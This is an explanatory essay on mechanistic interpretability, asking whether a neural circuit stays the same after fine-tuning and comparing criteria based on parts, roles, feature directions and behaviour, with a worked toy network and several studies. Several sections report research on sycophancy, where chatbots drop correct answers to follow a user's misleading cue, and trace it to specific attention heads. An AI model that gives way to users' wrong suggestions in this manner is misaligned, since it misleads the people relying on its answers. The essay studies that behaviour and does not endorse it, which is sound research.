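# When a neural circuit counts as the same circuit after further training

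## What is being asked when we ask whether a circuit survived

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network. It produces outputs for many examples, and an automatic procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the outputs. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. No one writes down the method a trained network uses to get its answers, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and one of its main products is the circuit, a description of the parts of a network that together carry out one task.

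Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or solve problems. Anyone who has found a circuit in the pretrained model will want to know whether it is still there afterwards. Several studies have reported results that could be described as the circuit surviving, at least in part, but each used a different test. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced chatbots' tendency to give in to a user's wrong suggestion to a few components that the pretrained models already had. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) reported that a model kept about 68% of a circuit's components under one kind of training and about 52% under another. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested separately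 whether the same components were at work and whether they did the same job.

### Models, components and circuits

The *base model* is the model before the further training in question. *Further training* takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, the common version being direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, each gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

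Which model counts as the base depends on the question. Gupta and colleagues follow the Tulu-3 training pipeline, which applies SFT, then DPO, then RL to one pretrained model. For a question about the RL step alone, the base is the DPO model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction training, so the circuit they find in their base may come partly from that training.

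Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it up through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream entering any layer therefore equals the starting numbers plus everything the layers below have added.

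Two kinds of component write to the stream, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between tokens by bringing over a weighted mixture of what is stored at the tokens in view. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It computes many weighted sums of the incoming numbers, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function and adds the results back to the stream. One such function is relu(x), which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The function's output for each sum is the value of one *hidden unit*.

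Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of some of the components and some of the connections, or *edges*, through which one component's output affects another. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, the likely next token is C. An attention head in an earlier layer adds information to each position about which token came before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in a later layer gives most of its attention weight to that position and raises the probability of C. In a small two-layer model, these two heads and the edge between them suffice for the task. Larger models do something similar with more components.

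*Activation patching* is the usual way to find out which components matter. The experimenter runs the model on one input but replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation on another input, or with the same component's activation in another model. The rest of the computation then runs with the replacement in place. The component's effect is the drop in some score between the normal run and the patched one.

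Gupta and colleagues used the method on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is B. In cases where a model switched from a right answer to the cued wrong one, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with the outputs those heads produce without the cue. Patching eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. This is good evidence that the selected heads carry the cue's influence in multiple-choice tests. The same circuit played only a modest part in free-form answers.

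*Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's task performance that the circuit alone reproduces. Rojas Nunez and colleagues write it as F(C|M)/F(M), where F(M) is the model's performance and F(C|M) is the performance of circuit C within it. Researchers typically measure it by replacing the activations outside the circuit with activations from an altered input and checking how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits usually account for 60% to 80% of the behaviour. The ratio can exceed 1 because the components left out may have been reducing performance. It did so in all the models that Rojas Nunez and colleagues examined: 1.02 for the base, 1.04 after SFT and 1.12 after RL. Each circuit therefore accounted for its own model's performance on the task, yet the SFT circuit contained only about half of the base circuit's heads, so high faithfulness in two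 models does not establish whether their circuits are the same.

A component's activations at one token are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in this space, called a *feature direction*, so that points further along it represent the concept more strongly and adding a little of it to the activations shifts the output accordingly. For example, researchers have found a refusal direction that can steer a model towards or away from declining a request. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They count something as a feature only if its activation predicts the concept and it causally affects how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour.

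### One thing over time, or two things of one kind

In ordinary speech, a thing survives a fire if it existed before the fire and still exists after it. Philosophers call the relation between the earlier thing and the later one numerical identity, which everything has to itself and to nothing else. Qualitative identity, or resemblance, comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* gives the example that a poodle and a Great Dane are alike in being dogs, and two poodles are more alike still. But two dogs are still two dogs however alike they are. A single thing can also have different qualities at different times, like the pan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), which is cold at one time and hot at another.

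"The circuit survived fine-tuning" can mean two things. It may mean that a particular structure in the base model persisted through training into the later model, perhaps in altered form. Or it may mean that the later model contains a circuit of the same kind as the one in the base model. Comparing the two finished models is enough to show resemblance, but showing persistence requires some account of what happened during training.

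It is easy to find circuits that resemble each other although neither survived from the other. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models that had the same architecture and training recipe and differed only in the random numbers from which training began. The models had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and in each model exactly one pair of attention heads was enough to carry the answer. However alike those pairs may be, nothing survived from one model into another, because none of the models came from another.

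Persistence in the strict sense has another problem. Fine-tuning works on a copy, so the same base model can be trained again in a different way. Llama-3.1-8B is the base of both Tulu-3 and Meta's own instruction-tuned model, and Gupta and colleagues found Meta's version clearly less susceptible to misleading cues. If the circuit in the base were numerically identical with the circuit in each descendant, the two descendants' circuits would have to be identical with each other, since identity is transitive. But a developer can alter or delete one without changing the other. Someone who thinks of objects as extended through time could reply that the two circuits are distinct objects that share an early part. Either way, a claim about released models has to rely on a looser relation than strict identity, either *descent*, meaning that the later circuit developed from the earlier one by continuous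 change, or resemblance.

In one of Rojas Nunez and colleagues' runs, the RL model kept 69.8% of the base circuit's heads after the first pass through the training data and 72.5% after the second, so some heads had left the circuit and come back. Those heads were physically part of the network throughout. Their membership of the circuit lapsed, or possibly the search procedure just failed to pick them out, since the search is itself an optimisation and its results vary somewhat from run to run.

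When we ask whether a circuit is the same after further training, it helps to ask "the same *what*?" The philosopher Peter Geach held that things are never simply the same, only the same cat or the same statue, and that one thing could be the same F as another without being the same G. Most philosophers reject the general doctrine, but the question is useful for circuits because a later model may contain the same attention head as its base and no longer contain the same name-copying circuit.

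Whether two circuits are of the same kind also depends partly on convention. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention is an unavoidable part of deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue similarly that there may be no single correct way to divide a neural network into parts, and that the better division is the one that serves the purpose at hand, whether prediction, control or understanding. The verdicts are not arbitrary, because once a researcher has fixed what counts as the same, experiments decide whether two circuits meet that standard. But a report that a circuit survived is incomplete unless it includes the standard used.

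Williams and colleagues take over from the philosophy of science a general account of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so as to produce some phenomenon. The account suggests where to look for sameness: in the entities, in what they do together, or in the phenomenon they produce. Interpretability researchers add the internal representations through which the work gets done. Hence four criteria:

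- By the parts criterion, two circuits are the same if the same components, with much the same weights and connections, make them up.
- By the role criterion, two circuits are the same if their parts play matching causal roles in the same algorithm, wherever in the network those parts sit.
- By the direction criterion, two circuits are the same if they represent the relevant quantities along the same feature directions.
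- By the behaviour criterion, two circuits are the same if they give the same outputs for the same inputs.

### A network that returns the larger of two numbers

The criteria already disagree about a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, a and b, and should return the larger. Its hidden layer has two slots. The unit in slot 1 computes relu(a − b), slot 2 is idle, and the output is

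y = b + g · relu(a − b), with g = 1.

The circuit consists of one hidden unit and four connections: from a to the unit with weight 1, from b to the unit with weight −1, from the unit to the output with weight g, and from b directly to the output with weight 1. The direct connection carries b to the output unchanged, much as information stays in the residual stream of a transformer, and the hidden unit adds the amount, if any, by which a exceeds b. On the input (3, 5), a − b is −2, so the unit gives 0 and y = 5. On (7, 2), the unit gives 5 and y = 2 + 5 = 7.

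Suppose further training has turned this network into one of three versions. In the moved version, slot 2 does what slot 1 did, with the same weights, and slot 1 is idle. The mirrored version computes y = a + relu(b − a). In the switched-off version, the hidden unit is intact but g is 0. The table gives the ordinary outputs and the result when an experimenter overrides the working unit's value with 4 on the input (3, 5).

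| Network | Output on (3, 5) | Output on (7, 2) | Output on (3, 5) with the unit forced to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Moved | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Mirrored | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Switched off | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The moved version matches the original in every column, provided the experimenter forces the unit in slot 2. An experimenter who forced slot 1 again would get 5 where the original gave 9, and might conclude that the circuit was gone. Whether that is correct depends on whether we identify a part by its position or by its connections. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that a head's position within a layer is arbitrary, so two separately trained models have no reason to put a given function in the same numbered head. He suggests matching components in other ways, such as by what they do or how they connect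 to others. This is right for separately trained models, but a fine-tuned model inherits its numbering from its base. If the work has moved from slot 1 to slot 2, one unit lost its weights during training and another acquired them, so someone who wants to know what training changed has a reason to keep track of positions.

The mirrored version gives the same correct output as the original on every input, because the larger of two numbers equals b plus any amount by which a exceeds b, and also equals a plus any amount by which b exceeds a. Input–output tests therefore can't distinguish the two, but setting the hidden unit's value directly can. Suppose a = 3 and b = 5, and we set the unit to 4. The original outputs 5 + 4 = 9, as if a had been 9, because its unit represents how much a exceeds b. The mirrored version outputs 3 + 4 = 7, as if b had been 7, because its unit represents how much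 b exceeds a.

He and colleagues prove the general point for a pair of small noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two networks. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. One trial is enough for the toy network because it has no noise.

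The mirrored version has the same *algorithm* as the original if we describe it as "start from one number and add the excess of the other", but not if we describe it as "start from b and add the excess of a". The intervention supports the match under the first description, since each network returns its starting number plus 4.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, found the same ambiguity in larger networks. They hand-built six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list in ascending or descending order and compare the result with the ordered sequence, while the other two detect duplicates by counting. From each design they generated 100 variants, all at least 96% accurate. They then scored whether two models share an interpretation, based on the similarity of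 the models' internal representations. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva argue that whether these are six algorithms or two has no good answer until one fixes a level of abstraction, and that definitions that try to do without one give pathological results.

Whether the mirrored version keeps the same parts and direction also depends on how we describe them. A list of components would show no change, because the mirrored version uses the same hidden unit in the same slot. A comparison of weights would show that both incoming weights have changed sign and that the direct connection now starts from a. Similarly, the activity of slot 1 still represents a gap between the two numbers, but the subtraction is reversed.

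In the switched-off version, the hidden unit still computes 5 on (7, 2), but the zero weight discards the result, so the network always outputs b. That is correct whenever b is at least a, so the network would score perfectly on a test set containing only such inputs. The fault shows up on (7, 2), where the output is 2 instead of 7. The intervention also reveals the fault on (3, 5), where the outputs agree, because forcing the unit to 4 leaves the output at 5. Three of the four connections are unchanged, and setting g back to 1 would restore the original network, but a search for the parts that affect the output would miss the hidden unit. The excess of a over b can still be read from slot 1, but it no longer has any causal effect, so the direction is no longer a feature by Barez and colleagues' definition.

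Real models show a similar but less clear-cut pattern. Most of the pretrained models that Gupta and colleagues tested already followed misleading cues in plain text. They rarely did so in chat format, largely because they rarely answered correctly there and so had no right answer to abandon. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues was enough to make it follow cues in chat format. Patching the eight heads that carry cues in Meta's instruction-tuned version undid 54% to 73% of the resulting switches. The similarity to g is limited, however. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads, which help determine where a head attends and what it outputs, into aligned models. The behaviour barely changed, so the difference does not lie in a gate on the heads' own output.

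For the three descendants of the toy network, the verdicts come out as follows.

| Criterion | Moved to slot 2 | Mirrored | Switched off (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Different if a part is its slot; the same if slots may be renumbered | Different in weights and wiring; the same if one lists only the components in use | Nearly the same, with one weight of four changed; different if a circuit includes only what affects the output |
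| Role | The same | Depends on the description: the same for "one number plus the other's excess", different for "b plus the excess of a" | Different: the unit no longer has any effect |
| Direction | Different axis; the same after renumbering | Depends on the description: the same axis for "a gap between the numbers", but the opposite gap | The same axis and quantity; no longer a feature if a feature must affect the output |
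| Behaviour | The same on every input | The same on every input | Depends on the inputs tested: the same wherever b is at least a, as on (3, 5); different wherever a is larger, as on (7, 2) |

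## The same parts and the same wiring

Each component of a language model can be identified by its position. L21H3, for example, is head 3 in layer 21, and anyone who has the weights of a base model and its descendant can subtract one model's L21H3 weights from the other's without a theory of what the head does. As the mirrored network showed, whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on how abstractly one describes the algorithm. The main attraction of the parts criterion is that whether they use the same numbered heads depends on much less.

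People can also remove, freeze or copy parts. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion. Removing a single one by setting its output to zero raised accuracy by up to 44 points on questions with a misleading opinion and lowered it by at most 6 points on plain questions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that takes few resources, freezes every base weight and trains a small correction to add on top. Gupta and colleagues copied between models the weights of the heads that carry cues.

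Suppose an engineer can suppress an unwanted behavior in a base model by switching off four attention heads. Before she tries this on the fine-tuned version, she needs to know whether the behavior still depends on those four heads. Knowing that the fine-tuned model uses the same algorithm isn't enough, because the algorithm may now run in other parts of the model.

### Tracking boxes in Llama-7B and its descendants

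Prakash and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of comparison in 2024, using models from 2023. They compared Llama-7B, a pretrained model with 1,024 attention heads, with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, and Goat-7B on arithmetic with LoRA. Prakash and colleagues made the third, FLoat-7B, by fine-tuning Llama-7B on Goat's arithmetic data without LoRA, so that every weight could change.

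The task was to keep track of objects in boxes. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14. The list names the object before the box, while the question names the box first, so a model can't succeed by finding the same text earlier in the prompt and copying whatever followed it. None of the three descendants had trained on this task, yet the two arithmetic models reached an accuracy of 0.82, against 0.66 for Llama-7B.

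The researchers found the circuit with path patching, a variant of activation patching that replaces a component's output along only one path, to one other chosen component, while the rest of the network receives the original output. The replacement came from a prompt with random labels, objects and question. If p is the probability of the right object in the normal run and p′ is its probability after patching, the path's score is (p′ − p)/p, so a score of −0.5 means the patch halved that probability. They started with the heads that most affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that most affect those, and so on backwards.

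This gave four groups of attention heads. If the question is about Box F, "structure readers" gather information at the earlier mention of F, in the list, about the clause containing it. "Position detectors" pick this up at the F in the question. "Position transmitters" carry it to the last token, where "value fetchers" use it to attend to the word "apple" and raise its probability. The circuit keeps all the MLP layers because the researchers wanted to know how information moves between tokens.

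Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff for how many to include. The researchers selected 90 and then dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. Each part of this circuit is a head at a particular token, so one head can count more than once. L11H23 appears in three of the four groups, and the 72 parts come from 67 different heads.

They then asked how much of the task the 72 heads could do alone. They replaced the output of every other head with its average and counted correct answers on 500 prompts. They repeated this in the three descendants, keeping the heads in the same 72 positions. The last column of the table comes from a later step, in which they ran a new search on Goat-7B.

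| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 slots found in Llama-7B | Faithfulness of the 72 | Accuracy with only the 175 slots found in Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Random sets of 72 slots scored at most 0.01 in every model, so the base circuit is clearly involved in the task in all four. But the 0.89 for Goat-7B is a share of total accuracy, most of which the model had before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training raised the whole model's accuracy by 16 points and that of the 72 slots by 7, so more than half of the improvement depends on heads outside the original circuit.

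Fresh searches in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B each produced a circuit of 175 heads in the same four groups. These circuits reproduced 0.99 and 1.00 of their models' accuracy, respectively. Prakash and colleagues describe them as roughly supersets of the base circuit and conclude that fine-tuning added components. In each, 54 of the base circuit's 72 entries recur in the same group. Thirteen of the other 18 are value fetchers, the group the researchers mainly credit for the improvement.

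The growth from 72 to 175 heads may also overstate what training added. The researchers set the size of the initial pool by hand, at 90 candidates for Llama-7B and 200 for each arithmetic model. The 175 slots found in Goat-7B score 0.77 when used alone in the untouched Llama-7B, well above the whole model's 0.66. The researchers suspect that some heads in Llama-7B work against the right answer, so silencing them helps. If so, the additional heads could already have contributed to the task before arithmetic training, and the search of the base model could have missed them. In another test that fits this reading, the full Llama-7B still answered 19% of the questions correctly after the researchers removed all 40 value fetchers, while the circuit without them answered none correctly.

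Next they tested what the heads do. Their method, desiderata-based component masking, uses training to pick out the heads within a group that produce a specified effect when patched. For example, one prompt might ask about the third box in its list, and another, with different boxes and objects, about the first. If patching some heads from the first run into the second makes the model name the third object in the second list, those heads carry a position rather than the name of an object or a box. All 40 value fetchers carried the object itself, while 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carried its position. No test revealed the role of the structure readers, so they were named only for where they attend. It also remained unclear what "position" means. Extra words at the start or end of the prompt barely changed the effect, but extra mentions of boxes before the relevant clause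 weakened it considerably.

The same heads had the same effects in the tuned models, and the value fetchers performed their function better, by 20% in Goat-7B. The researchers also replaced head outputs in the base model, Llama-7B, with those of a tuned model run on the same prompt, a technique they call cross-model activation patching. With the value fetchers' outputs from an arithmetic model, Llama-7B performed as well as that model. The position transmitters' outputs also improved its performance substantially.

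This is good evidence that the base model's later layers can use what the tuned heads write. It is weaker evidence that the value fetchers themselves improved, because they come last in the chain. Their outputs in the tuned model already reflect any improvements in earlier heads, so patching them into the base model transfers those improvements too.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism and does not fundamentally alter it. They used several meanings of "the same circuit" to get there. When they reused the 72 slots, it meant the same list of slots, whatever their weights. When they searched afresh, it meant a larger list that mostly contained the old one. In the masking tests, it meant that each group did the same job, which is the role criterion. In patching between models, it meant that the base model could use the tuned model's activations, which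 comes close to the direction criterion. None of these steps compared the weights. The results about roles and compatible activations are the most convincing. The parts criterion alone would give a more mixed verdict, because the new list dropped a quarter of the old entries and added more than a hundred. The researchers say that it will take more tasks and models to learn whether such invariance is typical.

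### Arithmetic in Pythia-1.4B and the "new circuit"

Llama-7B could already do the box task two times out of three, and its descendants were fine-tuned on data that had nothing to do with boxes. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that people don't usually fine-tune this way. They instead trained the base model on tasks it did poorly.

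The main model was Pythia-1.4B, a small pretrained model. The five tasks were adding and subtracting, multiplying and dividing, continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples, and finding the next value of a linear function. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B got 18% of the sums with numbers up to 300 right, and 16% of the sequences. After fine-tuning with the largest standard LoRA setting, it got 81% of the sums and 93% of the sequences right.

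The researchers searched for a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it. Their method runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, in which a plus has become a minus, for instance. It then scores each edge in the network by estimating how much the model's result would change if that edge carried the corrupted signal. The score is the difference in the source component's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the result is to that output. The gradient is averaged over five steps between the two prompts. The circuit is the top-scoring 5% of edges. These circuits reproduced over 80% of the model's behaviour at every checkpoint, except for addition and subtraction before training, where they reproduced 77.5%.

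To measure how much the circuit changed, Wang and colleagues defined a change rate for nodes (components) and for edges:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (Δsₜ / S₀) × 100%

Δsₜ is the number of nodes or edges that change between checkpoint t and the next, S₀ is the number in the initial circuit, and the sum runs over the n steps between checkpoints. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The circuits gained components in the later layers, most of the turnover in edges was in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning reorganises the edges into a new circuit. They found the same pattern with two other parameter-efficient tuning methods, with full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

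The formula measures turnover, not the difference between the first and last circuits. Suppose the initial circuit has 100 edges, 10 of which are replaced by 10 others in the first step. In the second step, the original 10 replace them. If we count both added and removed edges, 20 edges change at each step and the change rate is 20%, although the final circuit is identical to the initial one.

It is also unsurprising that edges change more than nodes, because an edge leaves the circuit as soon as its score falls below the cut-off, but a component leaves only when all of its edges have left. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts one edge per pair of connected components, which gives Pythia-1.4B 80,581 edges between about 400 components. The top 5% is about 4,000 edges, or roughly ten per component.

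The same pattern appears without further training. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares pairs of circuits for the same task in the same model, on six language tasks. The two circuits in a pair shared 49% to 67% of their nodes but only 4% to 6% of their edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five unchanged Pythia models, including the 1.4B one, varying only how common the words were. The searches found different edges for rare and common words, but the circuits worked across all the word lists. A shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes 330 searches for one circuit in GPT-2 small under varying settings. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared at least once and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

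So a large change in edges between two checkpoints might come just from running the search twice, and the change-rate formula does not correct for this. Two results in Wang and colleagues suggest that not all of the change is noise. First, the number of changes fell steadily as training went on and accuracy levelled off, which noise alone would not explain. Second, the researchers gave extra trainable capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when the same capacity went to five random layers and 78.4% for ordinary LoRA with slightly more parameters overall. The edge scores therefore locate where in the network the learning takes place, which only a criterion tied to location could do, but this does not show that the circuit is new.

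The study's choice of tasks also makes its circuits harder to compare. Before training, the model gets five out of six number-sequence answers wrong. The circuit found at that stage is a faithful account of how the model produces these mostly wrong answers, but it is unclear whether it is a circuit for continuing sequences at all. Training might therefore have created a new mechanism or made an existing one reliable, and edge counts don't show which happened.

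The two studies are further apart in their tasks than in their findings about parts:

| | Prakash and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Conversations or arithmetic, none of it about boxes | The tested task itself |
| Base accuracy on the task | 0.66 | 0.10 to 0.47, depending on the task |
| What counts as a part | A head at a particular token | A component, and each edge between components |
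| Circuit size | Chosen by hand, then pruned | Always the top 5% of edges |
| What they compared | Base and final model | Successive checkpoints |
| Did they test what the parts do? | Yes | No |
| Verdict | The same mechanism, enhanced | A new circuit |

Components were fairly stable in both studies, and Wang and colleagues report high node similarity before and after fine-tuning. The disagreement is about edges, which Prakash and colleagues did not compare between models. If Prakash and colleagues had judged by the number of heads, they could also have concluded that the circuit was new, since it more than doubled in size. If someone had tested the roles of the heads in Pythia's arithmetic circuits, those circuits might have been classed as an enhanced version of the old mechanism. To find out whether the difference comes from the tasks or the criteria, someone would have to apply both criteria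 to both sets of models.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) later applied the 5% cut-off to larger models in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. Like Prakash and colleagues, they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, in this case for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They studied anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on an estimate. The base and instruct circuits shared 64% to 66% of their edges. Within a single model, the circuits for a low and a high anchor shared 66% to 71%, so instruction tuning changed the edges only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

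Yet the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits could replace each other with little loss, while the base and instruct circuits sometimes could not. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of its own edges recovered 0.92 of the low anchor's effect, while the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered 0.29. We cannot tell from the amount of overlap whether the shared edges are the ones that matter. The amount also depends heavily on the cut-off. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports a Jaccard overlap for Qwen of 0.67 among the top 10 edges and 0.35 among the top 1,000.

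### The same heads at different strengths

Comparing every head's effect in the two models avoids the need for cut-offs. Chen and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that early heads, up to layer 16, carry the stated opinion to the last token, and late heads, from layer 17 on, retrieve whichever answer the model will give.

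They measured a head's effect as follows. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let D be the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the answer it switched to. For an early head, the researchers took its output in a run without the opinion and patched it into the run with the opinion. The effect is

(D after patching − D with the opinion) / (D without the opinion − D with the opinion),

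which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference. For late heads they used a different pair of runs, in which two answers had swapped letters and no one had stated an opinion, so that only the retrieval of the answer was at stake.

They then repeated this in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Among the late heads, 9 of the 10 strongest were the same in both models, and across all late heads the effects had a correlation of 0.96. The slope of the line relating effects in the instruct model to effects in the base model was 1.01, so a head typically had about the same effect in both. Among the early heads, 7 of the 10 strongest were the same, the correlation was 0.68 and the slope was 1.33. The ten strongest early heads in the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training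 barely changed the retrieval of answers and amplified the heads that carry opinions.

This is the most informative kind of result the parts criterion can give, because it shows which parts stayed the same and how much others grew. The growth may be overstated for two reasons. First, picking the ten heads that are strongest in the instruct model favours heads whose measured effect happens to be high there, which exaggerates the contrast with the base model, so the slope of 1.33 is the safer figure. Second, the instruct model kept its chat format, while the base model, which has none, got plain text. Gupta and colleagues found that format alone makes a large difference to whether a pretrained model follows misleading cues, so part of the extra strength may come from the format rather than the training.

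### Renumbering and rescaling

Chen and colleagues justify their head-by-head comparison by noting that the two models have the same architecture and tokenizer, which makes layer and head numbers "directly comparable". But as Trott pointed out, a shared architecture is not enough, because head numbers are arbitrary between separately trained models. The standing objection to the parts criterion starts from this point.

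An attention layer adds up the contributions of its heads:

output(X) = Σᵢ softmax(X·Qᵢ·(X·Kᵢ)ᵀ / √d) · X·Vᵢ·Oᵢ

X holds the residual stream, with one row per token, and d is the size of the head. Each head i has four weight matrices. Q and K (query and key) determine where the head attends, while V and O (value and output) determine what it reads from there and writes. The layer sums the heads' outputs, so swapping two heads along with their matrices doesn't change what the layer computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this and related symmetries for transformers. A layer with 32 heads has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orderings. A comparison between two models that relies on head numbers therefore relies on something that doesn't affect what the models do.

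Weights can also change without changing the network's output. In the network that returns the larger of two numbers, suppose we replace relu(a − b) by relu(10a − 10b) and change g from 1 to 0.1. The output is the same for every input, although three of the four weights have changed by a factor of ten. But the intervention from the last section, forcing the hidden unit to 4 on the input (3, 5), now yields 5 + 0.4 = 5.4 instead of 9, unless the experimenter also multiplies the forced value by ten.

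Multiplying an attention head's Q by any positive number c and dividing its K by c leaves the head's output unchanged, because the attention weights depend only on the product of the two. V and O can be rescaled in the same way. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general version for Q and K, with an invertible matrix in place of c, and notes that some ways of encoding word order restrict it. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that rescaling by c still works under that restriction, and proves that rescaling can put heads in any order of gradient size without changing any output. In one classifier, pruning by gradient size before and after such a rescaling removed sets of 22 heads that differed in four. The two pruned models scored 94.84% and 50.92%.

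The objection rules out any criterion based only on similar raw weights. It weakens the studies above much less. Rescaling Q against K, or V against O, doesn't change a head's contribution to the residual stream, which is what Prakash and colleagues and Chen and colleagues patched. Wang and colleagues score edges by multiplying a change in activation by a gradient, and Kim points out that the rescaling cancels in such products. Someone who wants to compare weights can compare the products Q·Kᵀ and V·O, which rescaling doesn't change.

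Renumbering is the more serious worry. A fine-tuned model inherits its numbering from its base because fine-tuning changes the base weights in small steps. For two heads to trade places, training would have to take both through many intermediate states, most of which would presumably work worse than either the starting or the final network. The training signal doesn't reward such a swap, since the final network would compute the same thing as the old one.

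The evidence suggests that heads keep their places during fine-tuning. The 72 slots from Llama-7B reproduced 97% of Vicuna-7B's accuracy, while random slots got nothing right. If fine-tuning had shuffled the heads, those 72 slots would have done no better than random ones, and the correlation of 0.96 between late heads in the two Llama-3.1 models would be very unlikely. LoRA keeps the base weights and adds a correction to them. One can compare these corrections only as wholes, because each is the product of two small matrices, and infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same product.

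The reply holds only if nothing but training happened between the two models. Kim notes that some tools for compressing models rescale weights across layers, or rotate a model's internal activations before cutting them down, while preserving the outputs. After such a step, an address in the compressed model may no longer point to what it pointed to in the base model, even though one descends from the other. Anyone comparing two released models part by part needs to know how each was processed as well as their ancestry.

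Continuity of slots also doesn't guarantee that a head keeps its function. L21H3 in the later model developed from L21H3 in the base, but training can change what a head does, or move its function to another head while the algorithm stays the same. Edges are more vulnerable to this than heads, because an edge is named for the two components it joins. If training has changed what both of them compute, the edge from L11H23 to L14H27 can appear in both circuits and carry a different signal in each.

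## The same causal role or algorithm

Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For part of pretraining, it did this with the help of L4H6, an attention head that finds the right name and copies it to the end of the sentence. The head acquired this function after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that when a head loses its function, other heads tend to take over and the model's performance holds up.

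By the parts criterion, the circuit that contained L4H6 is gone. But it would still be correct to explain the model's answer by saying that some heads detect which name occurs twice and others copy the name that occurs only once, because this describes what the heads do without specifying which heads do it. The role criterion compares circuits by what their parts do, and it also works for models of different sizes.

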